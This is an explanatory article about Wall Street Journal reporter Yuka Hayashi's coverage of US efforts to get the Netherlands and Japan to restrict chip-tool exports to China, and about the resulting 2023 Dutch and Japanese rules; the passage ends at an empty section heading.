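# Yuka Hayashi's Coverage of US Pressure on the Netherlands and Japan over Chip Tools

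## Yuka Hayashi's reporting and the chip tools it concerned

Yuka Hayashi is a former reporter for The Wall Street Journal who covered trade and economic security from Washington while the United States pressed the Netherlands and Japan to restrict sales of chipmaking machines to China. These machines, known as chip tools or semiconductor manufacturing equipment, turn silicon wafers into chips, and a handful of American, Dutch and Japanese companies make the advanced ones. In October 2022 the US government cut off many American sales to China through export controls, which require companies to get a government licence before selling listed goods, technology or services abroad. Dutch and Japanese companies could mostly keep selling. Washington's effort to change that led to an agreement in January 2023, new rules in both countries later that year, and later disputes over exemptions and over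 repairs to machines already in Chinese factories. Hayashi shared the byline on the Journal's story about the agreement.

### Career and bylines

Hayashi grew up in Tokyo, studied economics at Waseda University and journalism at Columbia, and began her career at Reuters. According to The Asia Group's staff profile, *Yuka Hayashi*, she worked for the Journal for two decades. From 2004 to 2015 she was a correspondent in Tokyo, covering Japan's economy and society and East Asian geopolitics. She spent a year of that time reporting on the aftermath of the Fukushima nuclear accident. In Washington she covered trade and economic security under the Trump and Biden administrations. The Hinrich Foundation's shorter profile, *Yuka Hayashi*, also lists the Obama administration.

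Hayashi's traceable work on chip controls consists of two Journal stories, both from 2023. She wrote the first, *Japan, Netherlands Agree to Limit Exports of Chip-Making Equipment to China*, with Vivian Salama in late January. The Japan Times (2023) reported that the agreement would extend some of the US controls to the Dutch company ASML and to Nikon and Tokyo Electron in Japan. The law firm Mayer Brown (2023) cited the Journal story in a client note a month later. The following sections draw on other sources for their account of the agreement, and the story's own text was not consulted.

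The second story, on South Korean and Taiwanese chipmakers with factories in China, appeared on June 12, 2023. Benzinga's *U.S. To Allow South Korean, Taiwan Chip Makers To Keep Operations* (2023) relayed its headline the same day.

Peter Landers, not Yuka Hayashi, wrote the Journal's story when Japan announced its own restrictions at the end of March 2023. *Japan Curbs Semiconductor-Gear Exports as Ties With China Chill* (Landers, 2023) covered the measure alongside the detention of a Japanese pharmaceutical employee in Beijing. The Hayashi in the accompanying photograph is Yoshimasa Hayashi, then Japan's foreign minister. No story by Yuka Hayashi has come to light on servicing, which includes the maintenance, repair, spare parts and software support that keep installed machines running. As a daily trade reporter, she may well have written other pieces that touched on chips, so this list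 may be incomplete.

Hayashi left the Journal between that June 2023 story and June 12, 2024, when the Progressive Policy Institute, a centrist think tank, published a paper whose author note described her as a former Journal reporter. No public source gives a closer date. In February 2024, the Journal closed its Washington business team and its Washington-based US-China team in a reorganisation that editor in chief Emma Tucker announced in a memo. The memo, which Roush (2024) printed in *WSJ editor Tucker on DC layoffs*, doesn't name any of the people leaving, so it doesn't establish when or why Hayashi left.

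Hayashi's later writing is mostly about other subjects. The Progressive Policy Institute's profile, *Yuka Hayashi*, lists publications from June and September 2024 on Nippon Steel's bid for U.S. Steel and on foreign investment in American manufacturing. In the first of these, *Behind Japan’s U.S. Steel Bid*, Hayashi (2024) mentioned chip tools in one sentence, describing companies like Tokyo Electron as "critical players in Washington's effort to limit China's access to high-end chips". She used this point to support a larger argument that American competition with China depends on Japanese cooperation and that Washington should welcome Japanese investment. She did not judge in that sentence whether the pressure over chip tools was wise.

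Hayashi is now a vice president at The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, where she oversees research for its Japan practice. The firm's memo on the December 2024 US rules, *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (2024), credits Hannah Feldshuh rather than Hayashi with preparing it.

### How a chip factory uses its tools

A chip is a stack of patterned layers, and a factory builds it by putting a wafer through the same steps dozens of times. A deposition machine lays down a thin film of metal or insulator, and a coating machine spreads a light-sensitive liquid, the resist, over the film. A lithography machine then projects the layer's circuit pattern onto the wafer by shining light through a photomask, a transparent plate that carries the pattern. The light alters the resist wherever it lands. A developing machine washes part of the resist away, and an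 etching machine cuts into the film where the resist is gone. Between steps, inspection and measuring machines check for defects, which the industry calls process control.

No country makes every type of chipmaking tool. American companies are the only or dominant suppliers of several kinds of deposition, etching and process control tools, according to *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, an early 2023 analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The big three American toolmakers are Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA. Tokyo Electron competes with the first two in deposition and etching, and it leads the world in machines that coat wafers with resist and develop it. A Bloomberg report, quoted in Slashdot's *Japan To Join US Effort to Tighten Chip Exports To China*, named Tokyo Electron and ASML as the two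 other critical suppliers that Washington needed for its controls to work.

ASML makes lithography machines. Its main rivals are Japanese, especially Nikon in the more advanced machines, and American firms sell almost none. CSIS put the combined Dutch and Japanese share of the 2019 world market for steppers and scanners, the machines that project the circuit pattern onto the wafer, at more than 99 percent.

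Shorter wavelengths of light can draw finer lines, so the light source largely determines what a lithography machine can be used for. The oldest type still on sale, I-line, was in wide use by the mid-1980s. Three kinds of deep ultraviolet (DUV) machine followed: krypton fluoride in the late 1980s, dry argon fluoride in the late 1990s, and immersion DUV in the mid-2000s. Immersion machines put a film of water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image. The most advanced type is extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, and only ASML makes EUV machines.

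The Dutch government stopped granting licences for EUV scanners to China in 2019, which left immersion DUV scanners as the best machines Chinese factories could buy. Engineers can still use these to make features much finer than one exposure allows by exposing a single layer several times with shifted patterns, though the extra passes take time and spoil more chips.

China had no replacement of its own. Its leading lithography company, Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, was marketing krypton fluoride and dry argon fluoride systems, but CSIS judged the best of them to be prototypes. CSIS also judged that the chips the company's DUV scanners could produce were more than fifteen years behind those that Dutch and Japanese scanners could produce.

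### The October 2022 rules

On October 7, 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls, announced new controls on advanced chips and chip tools for China. The rules began with a concern about artificial intelligence. According to The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), officials wanted to act before Chinese companies could acquire Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of the day, and while China's own chipmaking was still limited. They had privately told Nvidia in August that it would need a licence to sell the H100 and its predecessor, the A100.

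The October rules turned that instruction into a general threshold. CSIS's *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI*, written just after the announcement, says the rules apply to chips that both perform at least 300 trillion operations a second and connect to other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The second condition limited the rules to chips that data centres link together to train large AI models, leaving out those for games consoles and single computers.

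When the restrictions on Nvidia became public in September, critics pointed out a weakness in banning only chip sales. Chinese chip designers had struggled to win customers away from Nvidia. If Nvidia were shut out, its Chinese revenue would go to those designers and fund their next generation of products. CSIS agreed, but argued that the rest of the October package addressed the problem. The rules also stopped factories anywhere in the world from using US technology to make high-end AI chips for Chinese designers. Those designers would then need a factory in China, and the controls on chip tools were meant to keep such factories from reaching the necessary standard.

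BIS drew the line for factories separately for the three main kinds of chip:

- logic chips, which do the computing: those with FinFET transistors, whose channel stands up from the silicon like a fin, or anything more advanced. In practice this means the 16-nanometre generation and below;
- DRAM, or short-term memory: 18 nanometres and below;
- NAND, or long-term storage: 128 layers and above.

The nanometre figures name generations of manufacturing process, and smaller numbers mean newer generations. SMIC, China's most advanced maker of logic chips, had only just reached mass production at 14 nanometres, eight years after Intel.

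Two sets of restrictions applied to the tools. BIS created a new entry on its control list, numbered 3B090, for 11 types of machine that are useful only for chips beyond these thresholds. Most of them deposit metal films, and none is a lithography machine. An American company needed a licence to sell one to any factory in China. BIS would apply a presumption of denial if a Chinese company owned the factory, while applications for foreign-owned factories could get case-by-case review. Many more machines are used in both old and new processes, and the restrictions on those depended on the factory. SMIC could keep buying them for its 28-nanometre plants but not for its 14-nanometre plant, and CSIS concluded that Washington was trying to put that production line out of business.

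The controls also covered components, so that China could not build its own tools from American parts. Fortune (2022) reported that they also applied to "U.S. persons", a term that takes in citizens and green-card holders, who now needed a licence to help Chinese factories develop or make advanced chips. Export controls on China had never before extended to individuals, and the restriction threatened to make hundreds of Chinese-American executives choose between their job and their citizenship. It also mattered for the running of the factories, because many of these machines need the supplier's engineers on site to troubleshoot and repair them.

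It can be disputed how tightly Washington applied these rules. CSIS treated a presumption of denial as a ban in practice. A year later Fuller (2023), in *Tech War or Phony War*, called American licensing for chip tools "surprisingly loose" and found that the damage to China's advanced chipmaking was smaller than first expected. As evidence he pointed to the chips SMIC made for Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone. The two accounts are compatible, since CSIS read the text of the rules in their first week and Fuller looked at a year of licences. Fuller's is the better guide to what Chinese factories could get.

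### The room left for Dutch and Japanese sellers

The October 2022 rules largely did not cover machines that ASML built in the Netherlands or Tokyo Electron built in Japan. Washington could have restricted many of them under the foreign direct product rule, which covers goods made abroad if their makers used US technology or software. BIS applied this rule to AI chips in October 2022. It did not extend the rule to chip tools until 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). Until then, any limits on Dutch and Japanese tools had to come mainly from The Hague and Tokyo.

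The gap in lithography existed from the first day. American companies barely took part in that market, so stopping American sales did nothing to keep immersion DUV machines out of China.

For the machines that American companies did make, the slower danger was backfilling, in which a foreign firm sells the equivalent of a product that US firms may not supply. BIS had picked the 11 types on its new list because they had no foreign substitutes, so nobody could backfill them immediately, but CSIS explained why that might not last. Developing a rival to an established American tool would cost billions of dollars, perhaps tens of billions, and would probably win only a small, unprofitable share of the market while the Americans were competing. If the Americans had to leave China, a Dutch or Japanese newcomer would have that market to itself and could later use the income to challenge US firms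 elsewhere. CSIS estimated that China would need decades to replace the missing American equipment on its own, but as little as a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help. The second figure looks optimistic for machines that did not yet exist, and CSIS did not explain how it reached it. Still, the incentive was real. China spent $22.4 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2022, nearly double the 2018 level, and $35.5 billion in 2023, according to the Federal Reserve (2025).

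Early trade data show no sign that Dutch and Japanese suppliers quickly replaced lost US sales. In the last quarter of 2022, the first under the new rules, US exports of chip tools to China fell by 50 percent from a year earlier, according to The Aerospace Corporation's *Chip equipment exports to China tumble as U.S. pushes decoupling*. Dutch exports fell by 44 percent and Japanese exports by 16 percent. One quarter is weak evidence, since a few very expensive machines can swing the total, and a new product line would take much longer than three months to appear.

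According to CSIS, Washington acted before its allies had agreed to join because Chinese companies were buying equipment as fast as they could in expectation of controls, and because the administration wanted to show that it would not ask allies to bear costs it refused to bear itself. This was a gamble, because if the allies had filled the gap, American toolmakers would have lost a major source of revenue and faced stronger competitors, while China would have kept its route to advanced chips.

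The chips that mattered most for AI were those below the 16-nanometre line, such as Nvidia's A100, which the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes on a 7-nanometre process. Once Chinese companies could neither buy such chips nor order their own designs from TSMC, they depended on what factories in China could make, and so on the tools those factories could obtain. In testimony to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, McGuire (2025) called controls on chip tools the most decisive leverage the United States has in its technology competition with China. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised Congress and the president, had reached a similar view in 2021. According to CSIS, it urged Washington to work with the Dutch and Japanese governments towards a presumption of denial for exports of EUV and immersion DUV machines to China, partly to make it harder for Chinese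 firms to repair or replace the machines they already had.

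## How the January 2023 agreement was reached and reported

American officials were pressing the Dutch and Japanese governments over chip tools well before the October 2022 rules. In September 2022 a Dutch member of parliament cited a July Bloomberg article in a question to the trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher. The member asked whether Don Graves, the US deputy commerce secretary, had asked her on June 1 to stop ASML selling DUV machines to China, on top of the existing ban on EUV. Schreinemacher replied in November that the conversation was confidential, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Dassen (Volt) aan de Minister van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2022), a record from the lower house of the Dutch parliament. The three governments answered most questions that way over the next three months, so any account of the negotiation depends on a few public remarks and on what unnamed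 people told reporters.

### What Washington asked for

Alan Estevez, the under secretary of commerce in charge of BIS, explained the American position on October 27, 2022, at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. He said he expected "to have a deal done in the near term" with the Netherlands and Japan, according to the transcript, *A Conversation with Under Secretary of Commerce Alan F. Estevez* (CNAS, 2022).

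His main worry at the event was backfilling. He thought ASML or Tokyo Electron could eventually develop their own versions of the 11 types of tool on the new American list, and he wanted a deal before they did. He said American toolmakers had accepted the rules and asked mainly that their foreign competitors face the same standard.

The moderator asked why Washington hadn't waited for its allies. Estevez said the allies kept telling him the United States should have "skin in the game", and that the October rules were a "down payment" to show that it did. He also said that BIS had finished a very complex rule and "the timing just worked out".

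When asked what the deal would contain, Estevez said he expected allies to match US controls on tools designed for logic chips at 14 nanometres and below, and on tools for memory chips at the October thresholds. His answer fit the US request on backfilling better than the one on lithography, because BIS's own list of 11 items included no lithography machines. He conceded that a factory could use an older tool "over and over" to make more advanced chips, though not at scale.

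Estevez offered one incentive, which was to exempt countries with similar rules from the foreign direct product rule, as the United States had done for countries that matched its controls on Russia. This was worth little to toolmakers at the time, because the rule did not yet cover chip tools. A Bloomberg reporter asked how he would persuade allies to accept losses like those Lam Research expected, without compensation. Estevez answered that China's military advances threatened the allies too, and did not mention compensation. He denied that Washington negotiated coercively, and said some allies liked the United States "to be the bad guy" because it gave them an out.

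### What The Hague and Tokyo wanted

Both governments wanted to decide any new limits themselves, under their own laws. Schreinemacher told the newspaper NRC in November that the Netherlands "will not copy the American measures one-to-one", according to the South China Morning Post's *Dutch minister says can't blindly follow US diktat*. In the same interview, she said the country would probably introduce some controls on its own. She had already told parliament that export control was a national power, which the European Commission could not exercise for the Netherlands.

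On December 1 she sent parliament a letter on semiconductor export policy. In a debate later that month, a member of the largest governing party listed the policy's three aims: to keep Dutch goods out of unwanted uses such as weapons of mass destruction, to avoid unwanted strategic dependencies, and to preserve Dutch technological leadership and Western standards (Tweede Kamer, *Verslag van een commissiedebat*, 2023). These aims let the cabinet justify restricting ASML without referring to an American request.

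On November 4, 2022, a reporter in Tokyo asked Yasutoshi Nishimura, Japan's economy and trade minister, about reports that Washington was forcing Japan to follow its rules. Nishimura replied that Japan ran its export controls under its own Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act while watching what other countries did, and that he would not discuss diplomatic exchanges. His ministry, METI, published the answer in *Press Conference by Minister Nishimura (Excerpt)* (2022).

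The two leading companies had different financial stakes in China. China was Tokyo Electron's largest market, with 26 percent of its equipment sales in the year to March 2022, according to Reuters' *U.S. consults with Japan, Netherlands on chip restrictions as China pushes back* (2022). ASML already had more demand than it could meet, and it said in November that it could sell the 15 percent of its order backlog meant for China to other customers.

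Emily Benson of CSIS told the New York Times that the Dutch and Japanese feared that, in the longer term, foreign rivals would take their place if they left the Chinese market (Swanson, 2023, *Netherlands and Japan Said to Join U.S. in Curbing Chip Technology*). That fear helps explain why Washington needed both governments at once. ASML and Nikon compete in advanced lithography, and neither government had much reason to stop its own company while the other's kept selling.

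Chinese retaliation was also a risk. In November Xi Jinping told the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, that "we must oppose the politicisation of economic and trade issues", and on December 12 China opened a dispute against the American controls at the World Trade Organization. CSIS noted that China had often used trade restrictions to punish other countries, and it thought all three governments kept quiet hoping to give Beijing less reason to do so again. It also said the Biden administration had helped make the deal possible by respecting this secrecy.

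### From the December calls to the Washington talks

On December 9, 2022, Nishimura spoke by telephone with the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo. *Minister Nishimura Holds a Teleconference with H.E. Ms. Gina M. Raimondo* (2022), the summary from the Japanese ministry METI, lists cooperation on export controls last among its topics, after tax credits for electric vehicles. According to Choi's *US Requests Japan to Join Semiconductor Export Restrictions Against China*, the Japanese newspaper Sankei Shimbun reported that Raimondo had used the call to ask Japan to align with the American restrictions. Nishimura confirmed only that the subject had come up.

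Three days later Jake Sullivan, the White House national security adviser, confirmed that talks with both countries had taken place. He was responding to a Bloomberg report that Japan and the Netherlands had agreed in principle to join the controls. Bloomberg's sources expected the two governments to announce their measures within weeks, according to a repost by Malheiros (2022), *Japan, Netherlands to join U.S. in China chip curbs*, but no such announcement came.

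Prime Minister Fumio Kishida of Japan met President Joe Biden in Washington on January 13, 2023. The *Joint Statement of the United States and Japan* (Prime Minister's Office of Japan, 2023) promised "protection and promotion of critical and emerging technologies, including semiconductors" but did not mention export controls. At an event four days later, Kurt Campbell, the White House coordinator for the Indo-Pacific, said that Biden had raised the issue and that Kishida "was studying it carefully" and would respond appropriately (Reuters, 2023). Japan's ambassador, Koji Tomita, spoke at the same event of "very careful progress" and expected more in the coming weeks.

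Two days before Rutte arrived on January 17, Schreinemacher said on Dutch television that the Netherlands would not summarily accept the American rules, though she called Washington's worries justified, according to Reuters' *Netherlands won't summarily agree to US export restrictions on China*. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with Prime Minister Mark Rutte* (2023) mentions secure supply chains and critical technologies but not export controls. The White House press secretary confirmed that the chip restrictions "did come up", but only after reporters asked, according to the International Business Times' *U.S. President Biden and Dutch Prime Minister Mark Rutte meet* (2023).

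Dutch and Japanese officials returned to Washington for talks led by Sullivan, which ended on Friday, January 27, three months after Estevez's forecast. When asked that day whether the talks had covered a semiconductor agreement, Biden said they had, but that much of the discussion was private.

### The reports of that weekend

Bloomberg reported the story first. While the negotiators were still meeting, it said in a report carried by the Taipei Times that Japan and the Netherlands were "poised to join" and that the Netherlands would stop ASML from selling some DUV machines to China. After the talks ended, Bloomberg's *Biden Wins Deal With Netherlands, Japan on China Chip Export Limit* (2023) narrowed the description to "at least some immersion lithography machines".

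Other newspapers followed within a day or two. A Google News page lists Yuka Hayashi and Vivian Salama's *Japan, Netherlands Agree to Limit Exports of Chip-Making Equipment to China* alongside stories from Bloomberg, the New York Times, the Financial Times and Politico. The Journal's headline presents the agreement as fact, while the New York Times wrote that the two countries were "said to join". A headline can't show what sources Hayashi and Salama had, so other reporters' details shouldn't be credited to them.

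The Associated Press published its account, *Biden's huge computer chips campaign against China* (Durbin and Madhani, 2023), after a source spoke to it on Sunday, January 29. The account differed from Bloomberg's on several points.

| | Bloomberg | Durbin and Madhani (AP) |
|---|---|---|
| Sources for the deal | Unnamed "people familiar with the matter" | One unnamed person |
| Goods | Some advanced chipmaking machinery, including at least some immersion DUV | "Materials used to make advanced computer chips" |
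| Companies named | ASML, Nikon, Tokyo Electron | ASML |
| What officials confirmed | Rutte: talks were under way | White House spokesman John Kirby: talks took place and covered emerging technologies |
| What they declined to say | Dutch trade ministry: no comment | Kirby: whether there was a deal |
| Public announcement | None planned | Expected, date unclear |

The accounts differ over which goods were covered, probably because the AP worded its story loosely. It referred to materials for chipmaking, which normally means things like wafers and chemicals made by other companies, but the rest of the story is about ASML's machines, and the other reports that weekend concerned equipment. Bloomberg's account is more useful because it had more than one source and identified both the type of machine and the companies that would lose sales.

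No official had yet confirmed an agreement on the record. Graves came closest on Tuesday, January 31, when he told reporters, "We can't talk about the deal right now," and suggested that they ask the Japanese and the Dutch. *U.S. official acknowledges Japan, Netherlands deal to curb chipmaking exports to China* (Alper and Shepardson, 2023) called this the most direct acknowledgement by an American official so far, and reported that two people familiar with the matter had confirmed Bloomberg's story to Reuters. The outlets may have relied on some of the same sources, so the number of reports is weaker evidence than it appears. Graves's remark makes it hard to doubt that some kind of deal existed, but he didn't disclose the terms.

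### What the governments had agreed to

None of the three governments published a text, and some officials told CSIS that "understanding" was a better word than formal deal because some details were still open. ASML (2023) announced on January 28 that "steps have been made towards an agreement between governments". The company understood that the measures would cover advanced chipmaking technology, "including but not limited to advanced lithography tools", and would need legislation first. It expected no material effect on its 2023 results. Swanson wrote that the negotiations were likely to continue, and Benson told her that the three countries' restrictions might not match for months or years.

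Dutch and Japanese companies could sell the same machines after that weekend as before it, until their governments changed their rules or began refusing licences. Rutte had warned on the Friday that even if there was a result, it might not become "very visible". CSIS pointed out that the Dutch government could move from judging licence applications case by case to a presumption of denial without publishing anything, so that change might never become public.

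When the two governments acted, they presented the measures as their own. In the Dutch government's *Brief van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingssamenwerking* (2023), Schreinemacher told parliament on March 8 that "national" controls were in preparation. At the end of March, Nishimura denied that Japan's new restrictions were coordinated with the United States, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Japan tightens chip gear exports as U.S. seeks to contain China*. His denial is hard to take literally after months of talks on the subject. The January agreement is best understood as a political commitment by each government to restrict certain kinds of machine through its own laws and in its own words.

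### How CSIS worked out where the line would fall

In March 2023, before either country had published its rules, CSIS tried to deduce what they would cover. Sources with knowledge of the deal had confirmed that it restricted advanced lithography and prevented backfilling, but it was still unclear which lithography machines counted as advanced.

CSIS reasoned that EUV tools were certain to be included, since the Dutch already refused to license them for China, and that I-line tools were too old to help anyone make advanced chips. The cutoff for restrictions therefore had to fall somewhere among the three DUV types.

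Earlier work by two American bodies suggests what Washington would have wanted. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence singled out EUV and immersion DUV, with the same 16-nanometre threshold in mind that BIS later set for logic chips. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank, identified the same two types as China's greatest weakness that year.

According to CSIS, the Netherlands already licensed exports of items on the list of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among more than forty countries on goods with both civilian and military uses. The list covers lithography machines that use light with a wavelength shorter than 193 nanometres or can print features of 45 nanometres or less. Immersion DUV meets neither criterion, because it uses light of exactly 193 nanometres and the official formula for feature size leaves out the gains from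 exposing a layer several times, so only EUV was covered. Changing the list requires every member's consent, and Russia, a member under heavy Western sanctions, had made clear that it would veto any proposal, so a deal that went beyond EUV needed another legal basis.

CSIS found a legal basis in Article 4 of the European Union's export control regulation, which lets a member state require licences for unlisted goods that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction or the missiles that carry them. The Dutch cabinet could use it without a vote in parliament or the consent of other EU countries, which suited a coalition with a thin majority. CSIS thought this power was one reason BIS had written at such length in October about Chinese supercomputers and nuclear weapons. The argument was accurate, and by making it BIS also reminded The Hague that it had the power to act.

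The legal argument shows that the Dutch could restrict more than EUV machines, but not how much more. Article 4 would have supported controls on dry argon fluoride machines just as well as on immersion ones. CSIS inferred that the deal covered immersion machines but not dry ones from the two 2021 reports and from a political judgement that other European countries would more readily join a narrow restriction that left China free to make older chips. Bloomberg's sources had already named immersion machines on January 27, which was more direct evidence than CSIS's reasoning. CSIS was less sure about the rest of the deal, which it thought probably covered components for lithography machines and might also restrict consulting services and some materials and chemicals.

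## What the Dutch and Japanese rules of 2023 restricted

The Dutch and Japanese governments put the January understanding into law by adding certain chip tools to their own export control lists. Japan's additions took effect on July 23, 2023, and the Dutch ones on September 1. Neither government named China or copied the American practice of restricting a sale according to what the buyer's factory makes.

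### The Dutch regulation

In her March 8 letter, part of the Tweede Kamer's *Wapenexportbeleid* (2023) series, Schreinemacher wrote that the controls would cover technologies in which the Netherlands led the world, such as the most advanced immersion DUV lithography and deposition. She didn't say which machines counted as most advanced. In its *Statement regarding additional export controls* (2023), ASML assumed she meant its TWINSCAN NXT:2000i and later immersion models. It added that its less advanced immersion machines served makers of older chips well.

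ASML had guessed correctly. On June 30 the government published the regulation in its gazette, the Staatscourant, as *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023). It lists six kinds of product:

- lithography machines above a set level of precision;
- EUV pellicles, the thin covers that keep dust off a photomask;
- machines for making those pellicles;
- atomic layer deposition machines for the metals that set a transistor's switching voltage;
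- machines that grow crystalline layers of silicon or silicon-germanium;
- plasma deposition machines that fill gaps under 25 nanometres wide with insulator, leaving no voids.

The regulation also covers specially designed parts and accessories, and the software and technology needed to develop, make or use the machines. ASM, a Dutch maker of deposition machines, needed licences too, according to Bits&Chips' *Dutch export limits announced, ASM affected as well*.

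For lithography machines that use light of 193 nanometres or longer, the regulation sets one limit on resolution and another on alignment. To find the resolution, an exporter multiplies the wavelength by 0.25 and divides by the lens's numerical aperture, which measures how wide a cone of light the lens can handle. The machine needs a licence only if the result is 45 nanometres or less. At 193 nanometres, that takes an aperture of at least 1.07. A lens working through air can't have an aperture above 1, so dry machines don't need a licence under this rule. ASML's immersion lenses have an aperture of 1.35, which gives about 36 nanometres. The Wassenaar list used the same formula with 0.35 instead of 0.25, which gives 50 nanometres for the same lens, so changing the constant was enough to bring immersion DUV machines under the limit.

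The alignment limit exempted some of those machines. It concerns overlay, the accuracy with which a machine places a new pattern on top of one it has already exposed, which matters most when a factory exposes a single layer several times. Only machines with an overlay of 1.50 nanometres or better needed a licence, which left out ASML's older NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i. The Dutch rules therefore covered only part of the immersion range, not all of it as CSIS had inferred. The legal basis was also different. The cabinet relied on Article 9 of the EU regulation, which allows national controls for public security, rather than Article 4.

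An exporter applies for a licence through Dutch customs, naming the destination, the recipient and the end user. Customs can also ask for the sales contract and a statement of end use. The minister may attach conditions to a licence or withdraw it, including for reasons of foreign or security policy. The government expected 24 applications at the start and about 20 a year after that.

A member of parliament asked whether a clear dividing line would work better than judging each application separately. Schreinemacher replied that the risk was not the same for every transaction with the same country, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Eppink (JA21)* (2023). Judging applications separately let the government allow exports to one Chinese factory and refuse them to another.

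ASML expected no material effect on its 2023 results or its longer-term scenarios. In its *Statement regarding Dutch government's export control regulations announcement* (2023), it said that the controls covered only the NXT:2000i and later immersion models and that its long-term scenarios were based mainly on worldwide demand. When the rule took effect, ASML already held Dutch licences to keep shipping those models to China until the end of the year, according to TiPost's *ASML* (2023). The Dutch government later withdrew part of a 2023 licence for two of these models, the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i. ASML disclosed this on January 1, 2024, in its *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024), and said it affected a small number of Chinese customers.

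### The Japanese order

Nishimura announced Japan's measure on March 31, 2023. It added 23 items to the 10 categories of chip tool that already needed a licence, according to Nakagawa, Matsumoto and Zhang (2023), in *Japan Tightens Export Regulations on Advanced Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*. METI took public comments for a month and issued the final texts on May 23. CSIS translated them in *Updated Japanese Export Controls on High-Performance Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*.

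Eleven of the items are for deposition, four for lithography, three each for cleaning and etching, and one each for heat treatment and inspection. CISTEC, a Japanese export-control organisation, compared the deposition items with the American list of October 2022 in *半導体製造装置 23品目の貨物等省令追加に関する省令改正案の概要* (2023). It found that one Japanese item covered at least 95 percent of the American list and the other ten covered machines that the United States had not listed, so Japan's list went further than the American one.

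Japan's order was stricter for Nikon than the Dutch rule was for ASML. It used the same resolution formula but set no overlay limit, so Nikon needed a licence to export any immersion scanner, however old the design.

Japan's order restricted only some of Tokyo Electron's machines. It covers several kinds of deposition machine, and etching machines capable of making chips at 14 or 16 nanometres and below. But it covers coating and developing machines, the market Tokyo Electron leads, only if their makers designed them for EUV. Chinese factories had no EUV scanners to use with those machines, and the company could keep selling them the DUV versions freely. The Spokesman-Review reported that about ten Japanese companies needed licences for some of their products. They included Screen, which specialises in cleaning equipment, and Lasertec, which makes machines for testing EUV masks.

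Nishimura expected the overall effect on Japanese companies to be limited, although a reporter reminded him that about 30 percent of Japan's chip tool exports went to China. Later sales support his expectation. CSIS found in *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* that Tokyo Electron and Advantest, a Japanese maker of chip-testing machines, did better in China than in the rest of the world between 2016 and 2024.

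The licence requirement applies to every destination. For 42 countries and regions, exporters can use a bulk licence, which covers many shipments. According to CISTEC, these are the Wassenaar members other than Russia and Japan itself, plus Taiwan and Singapore. Press reports that these partners could import "without a license" were imprecise, because exporters still need a licence. China is among the roughly 160 countries outside the group. An exporter to China can seek a narrower bulk licence for one established customer, but otherwise has to apply for each shipment.

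News reports said Nishimura denied any coordination with Washington, but according to METI's English record of his press conference, he said he had exchanged opinions with allies, including the United States and the Netherlands, and that Japan was doing what it considered necessary in light of those talks. He denied only that Japan meant "to keep step with, or follow suit with" the American measure, because the content of the two measures differed. CISTEC's comparison supports his claim about the content.

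He also said "we do not have any particular country in mind", which is harder to believe. Tokyo had a diplomatic reason to avoid naming China. Reuters' *As Japan aligns with U.S. chip curbs on China* reported that some Japanese officials feared a combative American approach would provoke Beijing needlessly. The American announcement of October 2022 had mentioned China 20 times.

### How the three sets of rules compare

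The table compares the Dutch and Japanese rules with the American ones. It draws mainly on CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, a 2025 study of what each government can legally restrict. The Entity List is a BIS register of companies and institutions that sellers need a licence to supply.

| | United States | Netherlands | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed tools | 11 types, mostly for deposition; more from November 2023 | Six kinds of product, including newer immersion DUV scanners | 23 items, including all immersion DUV scanners |
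| End use | Licence for unlisted tools too, if the factory in China makes advanced chips | Unlisted goods only for weapons of mass destruction and military uses | As in the Netherlands |
| Named buyers | Entity List, including Huawei and SMIC | No list | List for weapons of mass destruction and some military uses only |
| Parts | Parts for Chinese toolmakers and advanced factories | Specially designed parts for listed tools | Legal category includes parts, but nearly all the new items are complete machines |
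| Work by nationals | Licence to support advanced chipmaking in China | No limit for chipmaking | No limit for nationals living abroad |
| China named | Yes | No | No |
| Licence decisions for China | Presumption of denial for Chinese-owned factories | Case by case | No presumption of denial |

The differences over end use and nationals' work stem from BIS's decision in October 2022 that helping China make advanced chips could contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Governments commonly restrict services and unlisted goods that might contribute to such weapons. The Dutch and Japanese governments have similar powers but don't apply them to chipmaking. CSIS concluded that weak legal powers could not fully explain the gap between the allies, since both governments had used existing laws to list new tools once they decided to act.

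Kevin Wolf, a former assistant secretary of commerce, told a Senate committee in February 2023 that the gap would hurt American companies, whose Dutch and Japanese competitors could still sell China goods and services that the American companies could not. Japanese industry saw advantages in the narrower approach. CISTEC's *貨物等省令一部改正による半導体製造装置の２３管理品目追加に関する意見* (2023), submitted to METI, welcomed a list of specified machines as clearer and less burdensome than an American-style rule on end use. An exporter can check a machine against a specification more easily than it can find out what a customer's factory will make.

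The list approach is also weak on resale. Japanese law doesn't control a machine that a buyer in one country resells to another, according to CSIS's *Key Differences Remain between U.S. and Japanese Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls*. METI can ask an exporter to report such a resale but can't punish it for failing to. Companies can also move production, as Japanese firms did after Japan tightened licensing for certain chemicals bound for South Korea in 2019, when they began making them at their Korean subsidiaries. Schreinemacher thought resale was a small risk for Dutch machines, because a buyer would need Dutch staff to reinstall one elsewhere, and that work requires an export licence. This argument is convincing for scanners, but less so for smaller and simpler tools.

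### One Chinese factory, two kinds of chip

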